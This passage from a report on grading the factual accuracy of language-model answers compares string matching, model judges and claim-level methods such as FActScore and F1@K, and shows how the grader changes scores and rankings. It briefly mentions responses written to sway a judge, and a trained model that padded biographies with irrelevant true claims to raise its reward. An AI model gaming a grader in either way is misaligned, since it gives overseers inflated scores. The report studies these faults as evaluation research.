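| 4 | "It was not Wout Weghorst but Virgil van Dijk" | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| 5 | "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match" | Unclear | Unclear | Correct | Correct | Correct |

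All five accept the surname and reject the denial, while plain containment does the opposite. The five differ on the response with a rival name and the response with a false side claim, so a model judge's score is hard to interpret without knowing the judge's prompt.

### How researchers have checked judges

Researchers usually check a model judge by having people grade some of the same responses and counting the disagreements. The designs of these checks vary more than a reader would guess from the headline figures.

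| Judge | What people did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Read 100 responses for each of the three labels | 2 disagreements in 300 |
| SimpleQA | Reread 56 human answers that the judge had marked incorrect | 15 of the 56 rejections were the judge's error |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Two authors graded 235 responses by the judge's criteria | The judge disagreed with one author on 23 responses and with the other on 33 |
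| Goloburda and colleagues | One annotator graded 50 responses per model for each type of question, by the judge's guidelines | 98.0% agreement on questions with a single answer |

In one of the two SimpleQA results, the judge is wrong less than 1% of the time, while in the other, more than a quarter of its rejections are mistakes. The results differ mainly because of who gave the answers.

The 56 rejections come from the quality check in which a third annotator answered 1,000 finished questions. The judge accepted the other 944 answers. If all of those were right, 959 answers deserved to pass and the judge wrongly rejected 15 of them, a false rejection rate of 1.6%. These 15 mistakes make up more than a quarter of the rejections because few of the annotator's answers were wrong.

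If a judge wrongly rejects the same 1.6% of correct answers and never accepts a wrong one, it will reject about 61 responses from a model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. About 1% of those rejections will be mistakes. For a model with 90% accuracy, the share rises to about 13%. As models improve, grading errors account for more of their apparent failures, even if the judge's error rate stays the same.

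Wei and colleagues examined only the judge's rejections of the third annotator's answers, so this check doesn't measure how often the judge accepts wrong ones. They state that their estimate of the benchmark's error rate assumes no false acceptances. The 300 hand-read grades cover both kinds of error, but they don't specify which labels the two disagreements involved, and they describe the exercise as informal.

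If both disagreements were among the 100 responses labelled incorrect, the best estimate is that 2% of such labels are wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.2% to 7%. GPT-4o had 60.8% of its responses labelled incorrect, so correcting the wrong labels would add 1.2 points to its score of 38.2% if 2% were wrong, and more than 4 points if 7% were.

Ibrahim and colleagues, who used longer responses, found more disagreement between the judge and people. The two authors disagreed with each other on 10 of the 235 responses, and the judge disagreed with each of them more than twice as often. On TriviaQA, the warm models' error rate was 4.9 percentage points higher than the originals', which is less than the judge's rate of disagreement with people. The judge's disagreement alone doesn't undermine the finding, because if the judge errs equally often on warm and original responses, its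 errors would only shrink the measured gap.

The rates may differ, for example because reassurance makes the answer harder to find in warm replies. The sample included models at different levels of warmth, so the study could have compared the rates directly, but it reports agreement for the whole sample.

Goloburda and colleagues made the judge's task easier by telling models to answer in one short sentence without an explanation, which leaves little room for side claims or long lists. The annotator followed the same guidelines as the judge. High agreement in these conditions shows that GPT-5 applied the rules as a person would, but not whether the rules or the reference answers are right.

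Jackson and colleagues compared four models as graders for AA-Omniscience and chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its grades agreed most closely with human grades. They don't report the level of agreement, so readers can't estimate either error rate.

### Repeating a benchmark doesn't test its judge

A judge may give the same response different grades on different runs, so researchers sometimes repeat the entire benchmark. Jackson and colleagues did so ten times for a sample of models. For each model, the standard deviation of the Omniscience Index across the ten runs was below 0.005.

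A standard deviation that small would be implausible on the published scale, which runs from −100 to 100. Changing one of 6,000 answers from incorrect to not attempted moves the index by 0.017 points, so the ten runs would have had to be almost identical. The figure probably refers to the index before multiplication by 100, which makes the standard deviation at most half a point. That is still small enough to support the decision to publish scores from a single run.

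A judge can produce nearly the same score on every run and still grade answers wrongly. If the reference answer for the largest city in Ohio is Cleveland, a judge that follows it will reject the correct answer, "Columbus", in all ten runs. Repeating the benchmark gives a more precise value for the measured score (m in the earlier formula) but doesn't reduce the difference between that score and the true accuracy (a).

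### Stress tests

Researchers can also alter a response and see whether the grade changes when it should. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Reliability Harness*, built software for this at RAND, a US research organisation. A language model rewrites a graded response in several ways, and people can review the results before the judge grades them. The main tests would work on a factual question like this:

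1. **Reversed answer.** The software changes "Wout Weghorst scored" to "Virgil van Dijk scored". The grade should change.
2. **Layout.** It adds blank lines, extra spaces or indentation. The grade should stay the same.
3. **Paraphrase.** It changes the wording to "the goal came from Wout Weghorst". The grade should stay the same.
4. **Length.** It writes a longer and a shorter version with the same facts. The grade should stay the same.
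5. **Repetition.** It submits the identical response several times. The grade should stay the same.

The software scores a judge by the share of altered responses that receive the expected grade. Dev and colleagues tried versions of the software on judges from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, using two benchmarks about harmful or dangerous content, one about harmful behaviour by AI agents, and one about the quality of school essays. No judge was reliable throughout. On three of the four benchmarks, average scores were lowest on the layout tests, which left the words unchanged.

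The judges had the most trouble with the essays, which they graded from 1 to 6. In the worst result for paraphrases, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 40% of the reworded essays the expected grade. Many of the wrong grades were probably close to the expected ones, since the judges' average error on the essay benchmark was between 0.23 and 0.48 points. Judges were steadier on the harmful-content benchmarks, where they gave yes-or-no verdicts. Factuality grading, which uses three or four labels, is closer to those yes-or-no verdicts than to the essay grades.

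The samples are too small for firm conclusions. Three of the benchmarks contributed ten items each and the fourth contributed 16, so 40% is four essays out of ten, and one more success would have made it 50%. None of the four benchmarks measures factual accuracy. The results are a good reason to run such tests on factuality judges, but they can't be used as an error rate for those judges.

### Where the errors come from

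Some errors arise because the prompt's rules conflict or don't cover a case. The judge then has to choose how to grade the answer, and another model or a later version of the same one may choose differently. Long responses make this worse because they contain more that a rule might apply to. In an early example from 2023, GPT-3.5 did much worse at grading long answers than short ones, often rejecting correct replies from Bing Chat.

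Researchers have dealt with long replies in two ways. Jackson et al. and Goloburda et al. restrict what the model may write, which makes grading easier but no longer tests how the model answers when users let it write freely. Ibrahim et al. keep the long replies and tell the judge to accept any that eventually give the right information. That should reduce false rejections but increase false acceptances on any benchmark that counts false side claims as errors.

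A response can also contain text designed to influence the judge's verdict.

#### What the judge learned in training

A judge can use what it learned in training even when the prompt supplies a reference answer. This knowledge can lead it to overrule a correct reference, as when GPT-4 rejected the answer "Jermaine Jackson" although the name was on the reference list. It can also help the judge, for instance by supplying the result of a football match.

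The judge has no other source for side claims, and language models often fail to recognise when they lack the information to decide. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety law, each of which required two documents. When the researchers withheld one of them, the right choice was an option stating that the information was not enough. GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time, and four other models chose it between 43% and 54% of the time.

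These rates come from models that were answering questions, so they don't transfer directly to judges. But a reference-only judge is in a similar position when it grades a claim about who won the match. None of the five prompts above includes a label for claims the judge cannot check.

The judge and the model it grades may also share the same false information. Ibrahim and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade responses from several models, including GPT-4o itself. Comparing the direct answer with the reference guards against these shared errors, but the reference doesn't cover side claims. If a side claim repeats a falsehood that the judge also learned, the judge has no basis for marking it wrong.

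#### Missing and outdated references

A model judge allows more variation in wording than a string comparison does, but it still relies on the reference list to decide which answers are correct. Goloburda and colleagues use one type of question that asks for a single example from a larger set, such as an animal that lives in the desert. The judge must reject any example that isn't on the reference list. A list of desert animals is unlikely to be complete, so a model can name a real desert animal and still be marked wrong.

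Judge and annotator agreed on 99.3% of these responses, but the annotator followed the same guidelines and would reject the same animal.

Feng and colleagues measured how much references can mislead a judge. They took 26 responses that EVOUNA marks wrong but that their annotators found to be true after looking up the facts. Reference-only judges gave these responses mean scores of 0.29 to 0.34. Judges that also received retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

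With the retrieved facts, a judge can detect that the reference is incomplete or out of date. Scores rose but stayed below full marks, so the facts did not correct every case.

The 26 responses are also a selected group in which following the reference always leads to the wrong verdict, so outside evidence can help most there. On ordinary questions with correct references, an irrelevant or mistaken search result could lead the judge to overrule the reference, and we can't tell from these 26 responses how often that would happen.

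## What happens to the false claims around a correct answer?

The response "Wout Weghorst scored, and the Netherlands won the match" names the right player but gives the wrong result. Exact match, containment and model judges each give the whole response a single grade, which can't show that one claim was right and the other wrong.

One argument for ignoring side claims is that the question tests one fact, and a grader that checks only that fact doesn't penalize models for writing longer answers. Suppose each side claim a model makes has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others. A response with nine side claims then has only a 63% chance (0.95⁹) of containing no false ones. A grader that rejects any falsehood would fail more than a third of this model's correct answers, but none of the correct answers from a model that has the same knowledge and writes only the name.

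The opposing argument is that readers see the entire response and can't tell which sentence the benchmark checked. Someone who comes away believing that the Netherlands won is as misinformed as someone who asked about the result and got a wrong answer. On this view, a false statement is a hallucination wherever it appears, and the model that wrote only the name deserves its higher score because it misled nobody.

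Some positions fall in between, such as Feng and colleagues' rule that only a material error counts. Yotkova and colleagues rank classes of answers and let benchmark makers reorder neighbouring classes to suit an application.

### Two verdicts on the same response

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023), in *FreshLLMs*, applied both positions to the same responses. Their benchmark, FreshQA, has 600 questions. Some have answers that never change, some have answers that change over the years or within a year, and some rest on a false premise, such as when the UK adopted the euro. The researchers tested models on 500 of the questions, read the responses themselves and graded each one in two modes:

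- In relaxed mode, the main answer must be right. False or outdated information elsewhere is acceptable unless it contradicts the main answer or changes how a reader would understand it.
- In strict mode, every statement must also be accurate and up to date. One hallucination, however minor, fails the response.

The response with the false match result passes in relaxed mode and fails in strict mode. The response that credits both van Dijk and Weghorst should fail in both modes because the extra name changes the answer.

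The results date from April 2023 and concern models that companies have long since replaced.

| System | Relaxed | Strict | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.4% | 28.6% | 17.8 |
| ChatGPT | 41.4% | 32.0% | 9.4 |
| Codex, an OpenAI model for code | 25.6% | 25.0% | 0.6 |
| Perplexity, which searches the web | 66.2% | 52.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-4 with search results in its prompt | 77.8% | 75.6% | 2.2 |

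GPT-4 scores higher than ChatGPT in relaxed mode and lower in strict mode. Changing the prompt could also move the two scores in opposite directions. Google's largest PaLM model scored 20.2% in relaxed mode and 20.0% in strict mode when it saw only sample questions and answers. When it reasoned step by step before answering, its relaxed score rose to 22.8% and its strict score fell to 15.4%. The added reasoning helped the model reach the right answer but also gave it more chances to make false statements.

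The gap between the modes, which Vu and colleagues present as a measure of hallucination, also reflects other faults that strict mode penalises. Strict mode rejects badly formed text, and it rejects the reply that the United Nations had 193 members "as of" September 2021 because the reader can't tell whether the number still holds. The researchers attribute most of the drop for GPT-4 and ChatGPT to outdated answers and refusals.

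According to their percentages, 232 of GPT-4's responses passed in relaxed mode, and 89 of those failed in strict mode. Of the 89, 41 were on questions with a false premise, 39 on questions whose answers change slowly and 3 on questions whose answers change fast. Only 6 were on facts that never change, where the main answer can't go out of date, so false side claims in the ordinary sense probably explain a small part of GPT-4's 17.8-point loss. Perplexity lost 14 of its 114 correct answers about unchanging facts, which suggests a larger problem with side claims.

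Researchers still use both modes. *Look Before You Leap* (Ryu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested ways of reducing hallucination in three small open models. Without any of these methods, the models scored 30.0%, 26.3% and 24.3% in strict mode and between 3 and 7 points more in relaxed mode. With one of the rival methods, a Llama model scored 13.0% in relaxed mode and 13.8% in strict mode. This is impossible under FreshQA's definitions, because every response that passes the strict test should also pass the relaxed one, so the grades must contradict each other on at least 0.8% of the responses. Vu and colleagues' automatic grader uses a separate prompt for each mode, which allows such contradictions.

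The names of grading modes, such as "strict" and "relaxed", don't have a fixed meaning. In *CMASS* (2026), a benchmark for systems that search for information, neither strict nor relaxed grading allows incorrect added answers. Relaxed grading differs only in allowing items to be missing from a list.

### Grading a response claim by claim

Strict grading fails a response whether one of its fifty statements is false or all fifty are. Claim-level grading counts the errors instead. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) developed an influential version for biographies. It splits each response into "atomic facts", short statements that each contain one piece of information, because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

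The method is easiest to follow with a longer example answer to the World Cup question: "Wout Weghorst scored from open play. He came on as a substitute and scored three goals in the final, which took place in Qatar in December 2022. Lionel Messi scored for Argentina. The teams were level after extra time, and the Netherlands won on penalties."

1. The grader splits the response into separate claims.
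2. It makes each claim self-contained. "He came on as a substitute" becomes "Wout Weghorst came on as a substitute for the Netherlands against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup", because a search for "he" would find nothing useful.
3. It retrieves evidence for each claim, from a fixed source such as Wikipedia or from a web search.
4. It decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
5. It combines the decisions into a score for the response, and the benchmark averages the scores over all responses.

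| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Weghorst scored from open play | Yes |
| He came on as a substitute | Yes |
| He scored three goals | No, he scored two |
| The match was the final | No, it was a quarter-final |
| It took place in Qatar | Yes |
| It took place in December 2022 | Yes |
| Messi scored for Argentina | Yes |
| The teams were level after extra time | Yes |
| A penalty shoot-out decided the match | Yes |
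| The Netherlands won | No, Argentina won |

The first claim answers the question and the other nine are side claims, three of them false. If T is the number of claims and S the number that the evidence supports, factual precision is

P = S/T

This response has a precision of 7/10, or 0.7. Containment gives it full marks.

FActScore is the average precision of a model's responses, not counting abstentions. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check the claims against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which uses a search engine, scored 71.5%. Precision was lower for less well-known people and for claims later in a response.

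Biographies suit this method because most of their claims are specific and Wikipedia covers many people. In 2024 Jerry Wei and colleagues (not the Wei who led the SimpleQA paper) extended the approach to other subjects with LongFact, a set of prompts that call for long answers, and SAFE, a program that checks the answers by searching Google for evidence on each claim. According to *HalluLens* (2025), a hallucination benchmark, SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its language model.

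Later programs keep the same sequence and change individual steps. VeriScore, also from 2024, extracts only claims that evidence could confirm or refute, and uses neighbouring sentences as context when writing them out. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes several other successors, including FaStFact, which extracts claims from larger blocks of text and searches only when the model has low confidence in its own verdict. *EAVer* (2026) trains one system for the whole job. The system groups related claims and stores the evidence, so ten claims about the same match don't require ten separate searches.

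### A target for the number of true claims

Precision favours models that write little, since a model could raise its score by giving only the facts it was surest of. It also doesn't measure how many facts a model gives. Min and colleagues estimated that GPT-4 and ChatGPT had similar precision, although GPT-4's biographies contained about 61 facts each and ChatGPT's about 37.

The usual remedy is to add recall, the share of the relevant facts that a response includes. But nobody can list every fact that belongs in an answer to an open question. LongFact's makers instead chose a number K, which stands for how many supported claims a reader would want. Recall rises with each supported claim until the response reaches K:

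R = min(1, S/K)

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is zero if the evidence supports none of the claims. For a response with at most K supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K).

| Response | Containment | Precision | F1@10 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right name and nothing else | 1 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| The right name and nine side claims, three false | 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
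| The same response without the three false claims | 1 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The wrong name and nine true side claims | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

F1@K gives the bare name a very low score, even though the name is a perfect reply to this question. The measure suits prompts that call for a long answer. *FactAlign* (2024), a study of training methods, follows SAFE's procedure and adds to each LongFact prompt a request for as many details and examples as possible.

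An answer with the wrong name and nine true side claims scores higher on precision and both versions of F1@K than an answer with the right name and three false side claims, because these scores count every claim equally, including the one that answers the question. A benchmark has to publish two results to measure both whether the model answered correctly and whether the rest of its claims were true.

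F1@K can also reward doubtful claims. Suppose a response is still below K, and the model could add one more claim with a chance q of being true. The new claim adds 2q to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. The expected score rises if

q > S/(T + K)

The right-hand side is half the current F1@K, much like the threshold for guessing under SimpleQA's F-score. With K set at 20, the response with seven true claims out of ten gains from any further claim that has more than a 23% chance of being true. Once a response has K supported claims, recall can't rise, so a new claim helps only if its chance of being true is higher than the share of existing claims that are true.

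The result also depends heavily on K. *HalluLens* lists GPT-4 Turbo's LongFact scores as 95.0 for K = 64 and 66.4 for K = 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8, but an F1@64 of 73.5, which implies roughly 39 supported claims per response. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) calls K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and reports precision and the number of supported claims separately. K is easier to justify when the task supplies a complete list of facts. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) gives models a list of claims to write up and sets K to the length of that list.

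### The same facts in short and long answers

If a model stated facts equally reliably in short and long answers, a short-answer benchmark would give some idea of how far to trust its longer replies. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš, 2025) tested whether models do this, using 600 Wikipedia topics, half from the most-viewed pages in its sample and half from the least-viewed. For each topic, an OpenAI model wrote five short questions and one long question that asked for the same five facts. The researchers checked all 3,600 questions by hand and found errors in 77.

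Sixteen open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) answered the questions in both forms. Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared the answers with the references. Its judgments matched a human annotator's on 92.0% of the short answers and 94.8% of the long ones.

Most models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in each form, and all but the two smallest did better on the short questions. The two answers about a fact received the same grade about 73% to 78% of the time. That is more than chance would produce, since a model that got 40% right in each form would have matching grades 52% of the time if the two were unrelated. But much of the agreement came from facts that the models got wrong both times.

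In the long answers, accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Position may explain the drop, but the later questions may also be harder, since the same model wrote all five in order. Measuring accuracy on the same questions asked separately would help to distinguish these explanations.

ul Islam and colleagues also describe a momentum effect. After four correct facts in a row, models were right on the next one 57% of the time, and after three errors in a row only 24% of the time. They interpret this as success and failure reinforcing themselves within a response. Some of it must also be selection, because four correct facts in a row are more common on easy topics and from stronger models, where the fifth fact is also more likely to be right.

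The study's prompts limited models to the requested information, and its grading covered only those five facts, so it doesn't measure false side claims. It shows that a model can give a fact correctly when asked for it alone but miss it in a longer answer. Together with the lower precision late in the biographies, this is evidence against using a short-answer score to estimate how reliable a whole reply is.

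### What can go wrong at each step

Claim-level grading replaces one decision per response with dozens, and a mistake in any step can change the score. Two programs can also judge every claim correctly and still score the same response differently because they split it differently. If the splitter keeps "the Netherlands won on penalties" as one false claim, the World Cup response has six true claims out of nine, and its precision falls from 0.70 to 0.67. If it also keeps "scored three goals in the final" as one claim, precision rises to 0.75. *EAVer* compares its claims with a list that people prepared, and it counts both missing and extra claims as errors.

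Making claims self-contained can spread an error. The example wrongly calls the match the final. If the program copies that mistake into the claims about Weghorst, they become "Weghorst scored from open play in the final" and "Weghorst came on as a substitute in the final". Both are false, so precision drops to 0.5, and the correct answer to the question counts as an error.

#### Evidence

A claim without support isn't necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of Perplexity's claims that annotators had labelled unsupported. Ten directly contradicted a single Wikipedia sentence in words such as names and dates, and another three contradicted one less directly. For seven, the annotators had to read the whole page, often because it lacked a fact that should have been there. One of these claims was that the actor Kang Ji-hwan had donated to charity, which his page doesn't mention. Five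 claims were subjective, one came from a fault in Wikipedia, one was irrelevant, and three were the annotators' mistakes. One of these mistakes concerned the writer Zamfir Arbore, whose work for a newspaper appears on the newspaper's page but not on his own.

Any reference can leave out accurate side claims, and a narrow one leaves out more. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026) accepts a claim only if the expected response supports it, so accurate extra advice counts as unsupported.

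*FactAlign* replaced SAFE's Google search with Wikipedia to save money. The number of supported claims per response still correlated strongly with SAFE's count (0.93), but the correlation for unsupported claims was lower (0.82). The paper treats the change as minor, though the lower correlation is the relevant one for counting false claims around a correct answer.

#### The judge

A model usually decides whether the evidence supports a claim, so its errors affect the score. Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT, without giving it evidence, whether claims were true. It accepted 90.1% of the claims in biographies ChatGPT had written, while human annotators accepted 58.3%. When given passages from Wikipedia, it accepted 65.1%. Without the passages, it also ranked ChatGPT above Perplexity, the reverse of the human ranking.

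The FActScore paper reports an error rate below 2% for its automatic method, but this is the difference between the average automatic and human scores, so false acceptances and false rejections can cancel. The figure also depends on choosing the best version of the method for each system evaluated. The version that came within 0.4 points of the human score for ChatGPT was 9.9 points off for Perplexity.

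The results are weaker for agreement on individual claims. *MAD-Fact* (2025) reports that SAFE agreed with crowdsourced annotators on 72% of claims, and that SAFE was right in 76 of 100 randomly chosen disagreements. If the two were right whenever they agreed, SAFE would be wrong on about 7% of claims and the annotators on about 21%. Any errors they shared would raise both figures.

A program can also have high overall agreement with the correct labels but detect false claims poorly. If 95% of the claims in a test set are true, a program that accepts every claim agrees with the labels 95% of the time but detects none of the false ones. *EAVer* therefore weights performance on supported and unsupported claims equally and reports a false support rate separately.

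#### Cost

Human checking cost Min and colleagues about $4 per response, so checking the 6,500 biographies in their later comparison by hand would have cost $26,000. Automatic checking is cheaper, but it still costs far more than grading the answer alone. If a model made ten claims for each of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, the grader would have to check 43,260 claims instead of one answer per question, and most of those claims would need a search. This is a practical reason why short-answer benchmarks leave side claims unchecked.

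#### Which claims should count

FActScore gives every claim the same weight, so a wrong birthplace lowers the score as much as a wrong middle initial. It also doesn't penalize important omissions. Min and colleagues include a biography of Mary I of England that has high precision but never explains how she regained her place in the succession and became queen. *Beyond Precision* (2026) addresses omissions by extracting reference facts from documents about the question and weighting recall by each fact's importance.

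The way a benchmark treats irrelevant claims can change its results considerably. The human version of FActScore labels them separately but keeps them in the denominator, so they lower the score. Without them, Perplexity's score would rise from 71.5% to about 85%, and ChatGPT's from 58.3% to about 65%. Perplexity had more irrelevant claims because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person it was describing.

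Automatic metrics tend to have the opposite fault and give credit for any claim the evidence supports, even an irrelevant one. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one small Llama model with five methods designed to improve factuality. When they filtered out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that produced long answers, because true but irrelevant claims had been raising the scores.

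This fault matters more when developers train models on the same kind of score. One of the five methods uses a reward that includes the term S/(1 + T), which is 1/2 for a single true claim and 10/11 for ten, whatever the claims are about. Amatya and colleagues reproduced this method and found that 36% of the trained model's biographies contained supported claims irrelevant to the prompt. None of the five methods beat the untrained model significantly overall on their common benchmark, and the choice of evidence source, K or judge changed the results more than any method did.

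## How far does each method change benchmark scores and rankings?

In each of three studies, several graders scored the same set of responses, which people had also judged, so any difference between the scores within a study comes from the graders. Two of the studies date from 2023, and the third, from 2026, mainly regrades responses that systems wrote in 2023. The scores are out of date as a guide to current models, but they show how much a score depends on the grader.

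### Twelve systems on 301 questions

Kamalloo and colleagues compared four automatic graders with human verdicts on 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions. The researchers gave the human verdicts themselves. Ten of the systems used retrieval, and the other two were versions of InstructGPT. The "zero-shot" version was given only the question, while the "few-shot" version was first given sample questions with answers. InstructGPT was also the model judge.

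The table gives five of the 12 systems, in the order of their human scores.

| System | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | Model judge | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, few-shot | 33.9% | 50.5% | 59.5% | 67.8% | 75.8% |
| EMDR², a retrieval system | 53.2% | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.4% | 73.1% |
| FiD-KD, a retrieval system | 50.8% | 61.2% | 65.8% | 70.4% | 73.1% |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 12.6% | 27.5% | 63.5% | 77.1% | 71.4% |
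| DPR, a retrieval system | 45.9% | 52.3% | 52.5% | 55.1% | 58.8% |

None of the automatic graders ranks the same system first as human graders do. Zero-shot InstructGPT comes last by exact match, 21 points behind the next system, but the model judge ranks it first and human graders rank it joint fourth.

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree, from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. It is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs, with a small adjustment for ties. Twelve systems make 66 pairs. Exact match puts 39 of them in the same order as the human ranking and reverses 24, and the other three are ties, which gives a tau of 0.23.

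The first row of the next table gives the published values. The second row gives the results of the same formula using the published scores of only the ten retrieval systems.

| Systems in the ranking | Exact match | Token F1 | BEM | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| The ten retrieval systems | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

Most of the disagreement comes from InstructGPT, which is in 17 of the 24 pairs of systems whose order exact match reverses. Among systems that write in a similar style, BEM and the model judge produce almost the same ranking as people do, and even token F1 comes fairly close. Some of the remaining reversals are probably due to chance. Each question is worth a third of a percentage point, so only five answers separate EMDR² from the systems tied at 71.4%.

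The model judge scored zero-shot InstructGPT 5.7 points too high and every other system between 2.3 and 8.0 points too low. The zero-shot answers tended to be long statements with extra information, some of it invented. Their length is a better explanation for the high score than the judge favouring its own writing, because the largest shortfall was for InstructGPT's own few-shot answers.

People rejected 86 of the zero-shot answers, and Kamalloo and colleagues found unsupported claims in 47 of these. The InstructGPT judge accepted 30 of the 47, BEM accepted 18, and GPT-4, which they also tried as a judge, accepted 9. The three graders therefore accepted at least 35%, 21% and 10% of the 86 wrong answers. The true rates may be higher, because these counts leave out the other 39.

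Kamalloo and colleagues concluded in 2023 that nothing could yet replace human grading for long answers. *Towards Robust QA Evaluation via Open LLMs* (Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin, 2024) reported much better results on the same answers, using newer judges that were given a few graded examples, each with an explanation before the verdict. GPT-4 Turbo then reached a tau of 0.91. Zephyr, an open model small enough to run on one graphics processor, reached 0.81 when it graded each answer three times and the majority decided, but only 0.64 without the examples and the vote. The researchers wanted open judges partly because companies withdraw their models. In January 2024, OpenAI had retired text-davinci-003, the version of InstructGPT used as the 2023 judge.

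In that study, a judge could rank systems well and still score them inaccurately. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched GPT-4 Turbo's tau of 0.91, but its scores averaged 7.4 points below the human scores, compared with 2.4 points for GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-3.5 Turbo could still rank the systems well because its scores were too low by a similar amount for each one, between 5.3 and 9.0 points.

The choice of grader can also determine whether newer systems appear to beat older ones. In their 2023 paper, Kamalloo and colleagues ran seven of the systems on CuratedTREC 2002, the older question set with string patterns as references. The best system in the original 2002 competition scored 88.1%. All seven newer systems scored lower than that under pattern matching, BEM and the model judge, but under human grading the two versions of InstructGPT scored 1.9 and 2.9 points higher. However, people graded only the newer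 systems' answers, so the 2002 score appears to come from patterns alone. If it does, the comparison mixes two graders, and the old system would lead again if human grading raised its score by three points.

### A judge that ranked the best system last

In the second study, called EVOUNA, Wang and colleagues compared string matching and a GPT-3.5 judge with human verdicts on answers from five systems. For string matching, they used exact match for the retrieval system (FiD) and containment for the other four.

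| System | Natural Questions: people | String match | GPT-3.5 judge | TriviaQA: people | String match | GPT-3.5 judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 79.9% | 65.4% | 54.1% | 89.6% | 81.6% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 | 78.8% | 61.8% | 66.2% | 90.2% | 82.1% | 85.8% |
| ChatGPT | 73.0% | 57.9% | 63.0% | 84.5% | 76.7% | 81.0% |
| FiD | 68.9% | 59.2% | 67.3% | 81.5% | 73.5% | 79.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.5% | 50.7% | 58.8% | 78.4% | 71.0% | 72.2% |

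The paper also contains a second, conflicting set of human scores, in which ChatGPT gets 63.0% on Natural Questions instead of 73.0%. This set is probably a mistake, because the paper's other results support the scores in the table above. Multiplying the share of responses a grader accepts by its precision (the share of accepted responses that are correct) gives the share that are both accepted and correct. Dividing that by recall (the share of correct responses that the grader accepts) gives the share that are correct, which is the human score. For ChatGPT, containment accepted 57.9% of the responses with a precision of 96.0% and a recall of 76.2%, which gives 57.9 × 0.960 / 0.762, or 72.9%. The same calculation comes within 0.2 points of the table for all ten human scores.

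String matching ranks the systems almost as human graders do. On TriviaQA it gives exactly the human order, although the paper's text says that no automatic grader did. On Natural Questions it reverses one of the ten pairs, FiD and ChatGPT. It underrates every system on TriviaQA by 7 to 8 points, and because the error is nearly the same for each, it doesn't change the order. On Natural Questions the shortfall varies from 9.7 to 17.0 points. TriviaQA's longer lists of aliases probably explain why its shortfall is smaller and more even.

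The GPT-3.5 judge gives scores closer to the human scores for most systems, but it ranks Bing Chat last on Natural Questions, where human graders ranked it first. It reverses the human order for six of the ten pairs of systems, which gives a tau of −0.2. Its verdicts on Bing Chat's long answers were right 69.5% of the time, while marking all of those answers correct would have been right 79.9% of the time.

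Wang and colleagues also tried BERT-Score, which compares numerical representations of the words in two texts. Over all five systems on Natural Questions, it accepted 72.5% of the responses, and people accepted 71.7%. It misjudged almost 29% of the responses, but the totals were close because it made about as many false acceptances as false rejections. It ranked the five systems in the same wrong order as the GPT-3.5 judge.

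#### The same judge with different instructions

The GPT-3.5 judge in EVOUNA and the InstructGPT judge in Kamalloo and colleagues' study were the same model, text-davinci-003. Both studies also had that model answer questions from Natural Questions without giving it examples, so their results can be compared.

| Study | Judge's score for text-davinci-003 | Human score | Judge's error |
|---|---|---|---|
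| Kamalloo and colleagues | 77.1% | 71.4% | +5.7 |
| Wang and colleagues | 58.8% | 65.5% | −6.7 |

The judge is too lenient in one study and too strict in the other. The studies used different samples of questions, and human graders assessed truth in one and agreement with the references in the other. Those differences could easily account for the 6-point gap between the human scores, but are less likely to explain the 18-point gap between the judge's scores. The judge's instructions probably matter more. Kamalloo and colleagues asked the judge only whether the candidate answer was correct, while Wang and colleagues asked it to judge the answer "according to the question and golden answers".

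Wang and colleagues' own tests support this explanation. They tried five prompts on the same Bing Chat answers:

- The original prompt produced 69.5% correct verdicts.
- An instruction to ignore background information lowered this to 65.7%.
- A request for reasons lowered it to 55.6%.
- Four worked examples raised it to 75.3%.
- An instruction to reason step by step raised it to 80.4%.

The step-by-step prompt lowered the judge's accuracy on FiD's short answers from 93.6% to 90.2%. On Bing Chat, even the best prompt did slightly worse than containment, which was right 82.3% of the time. One prompt therefore may not suit every system in a comparison.

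### Nine graders on one sample

Feng and colleagues provide the most complete comparison. They ran nine graders on their 998 EVOUNA responses and measured the errors against labels based on the facts. One of the nine is their own FactForm, which accepts an answer that matches a reference and otherwise consults evidence from Wikipedia. All the judges ran on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

The last two columns use the earlier formula, m = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)l. The first gives the measured score of a model whose true accuracy is 70%. The second gives the measured gap between two models whose true accuracies are 10 points apart.

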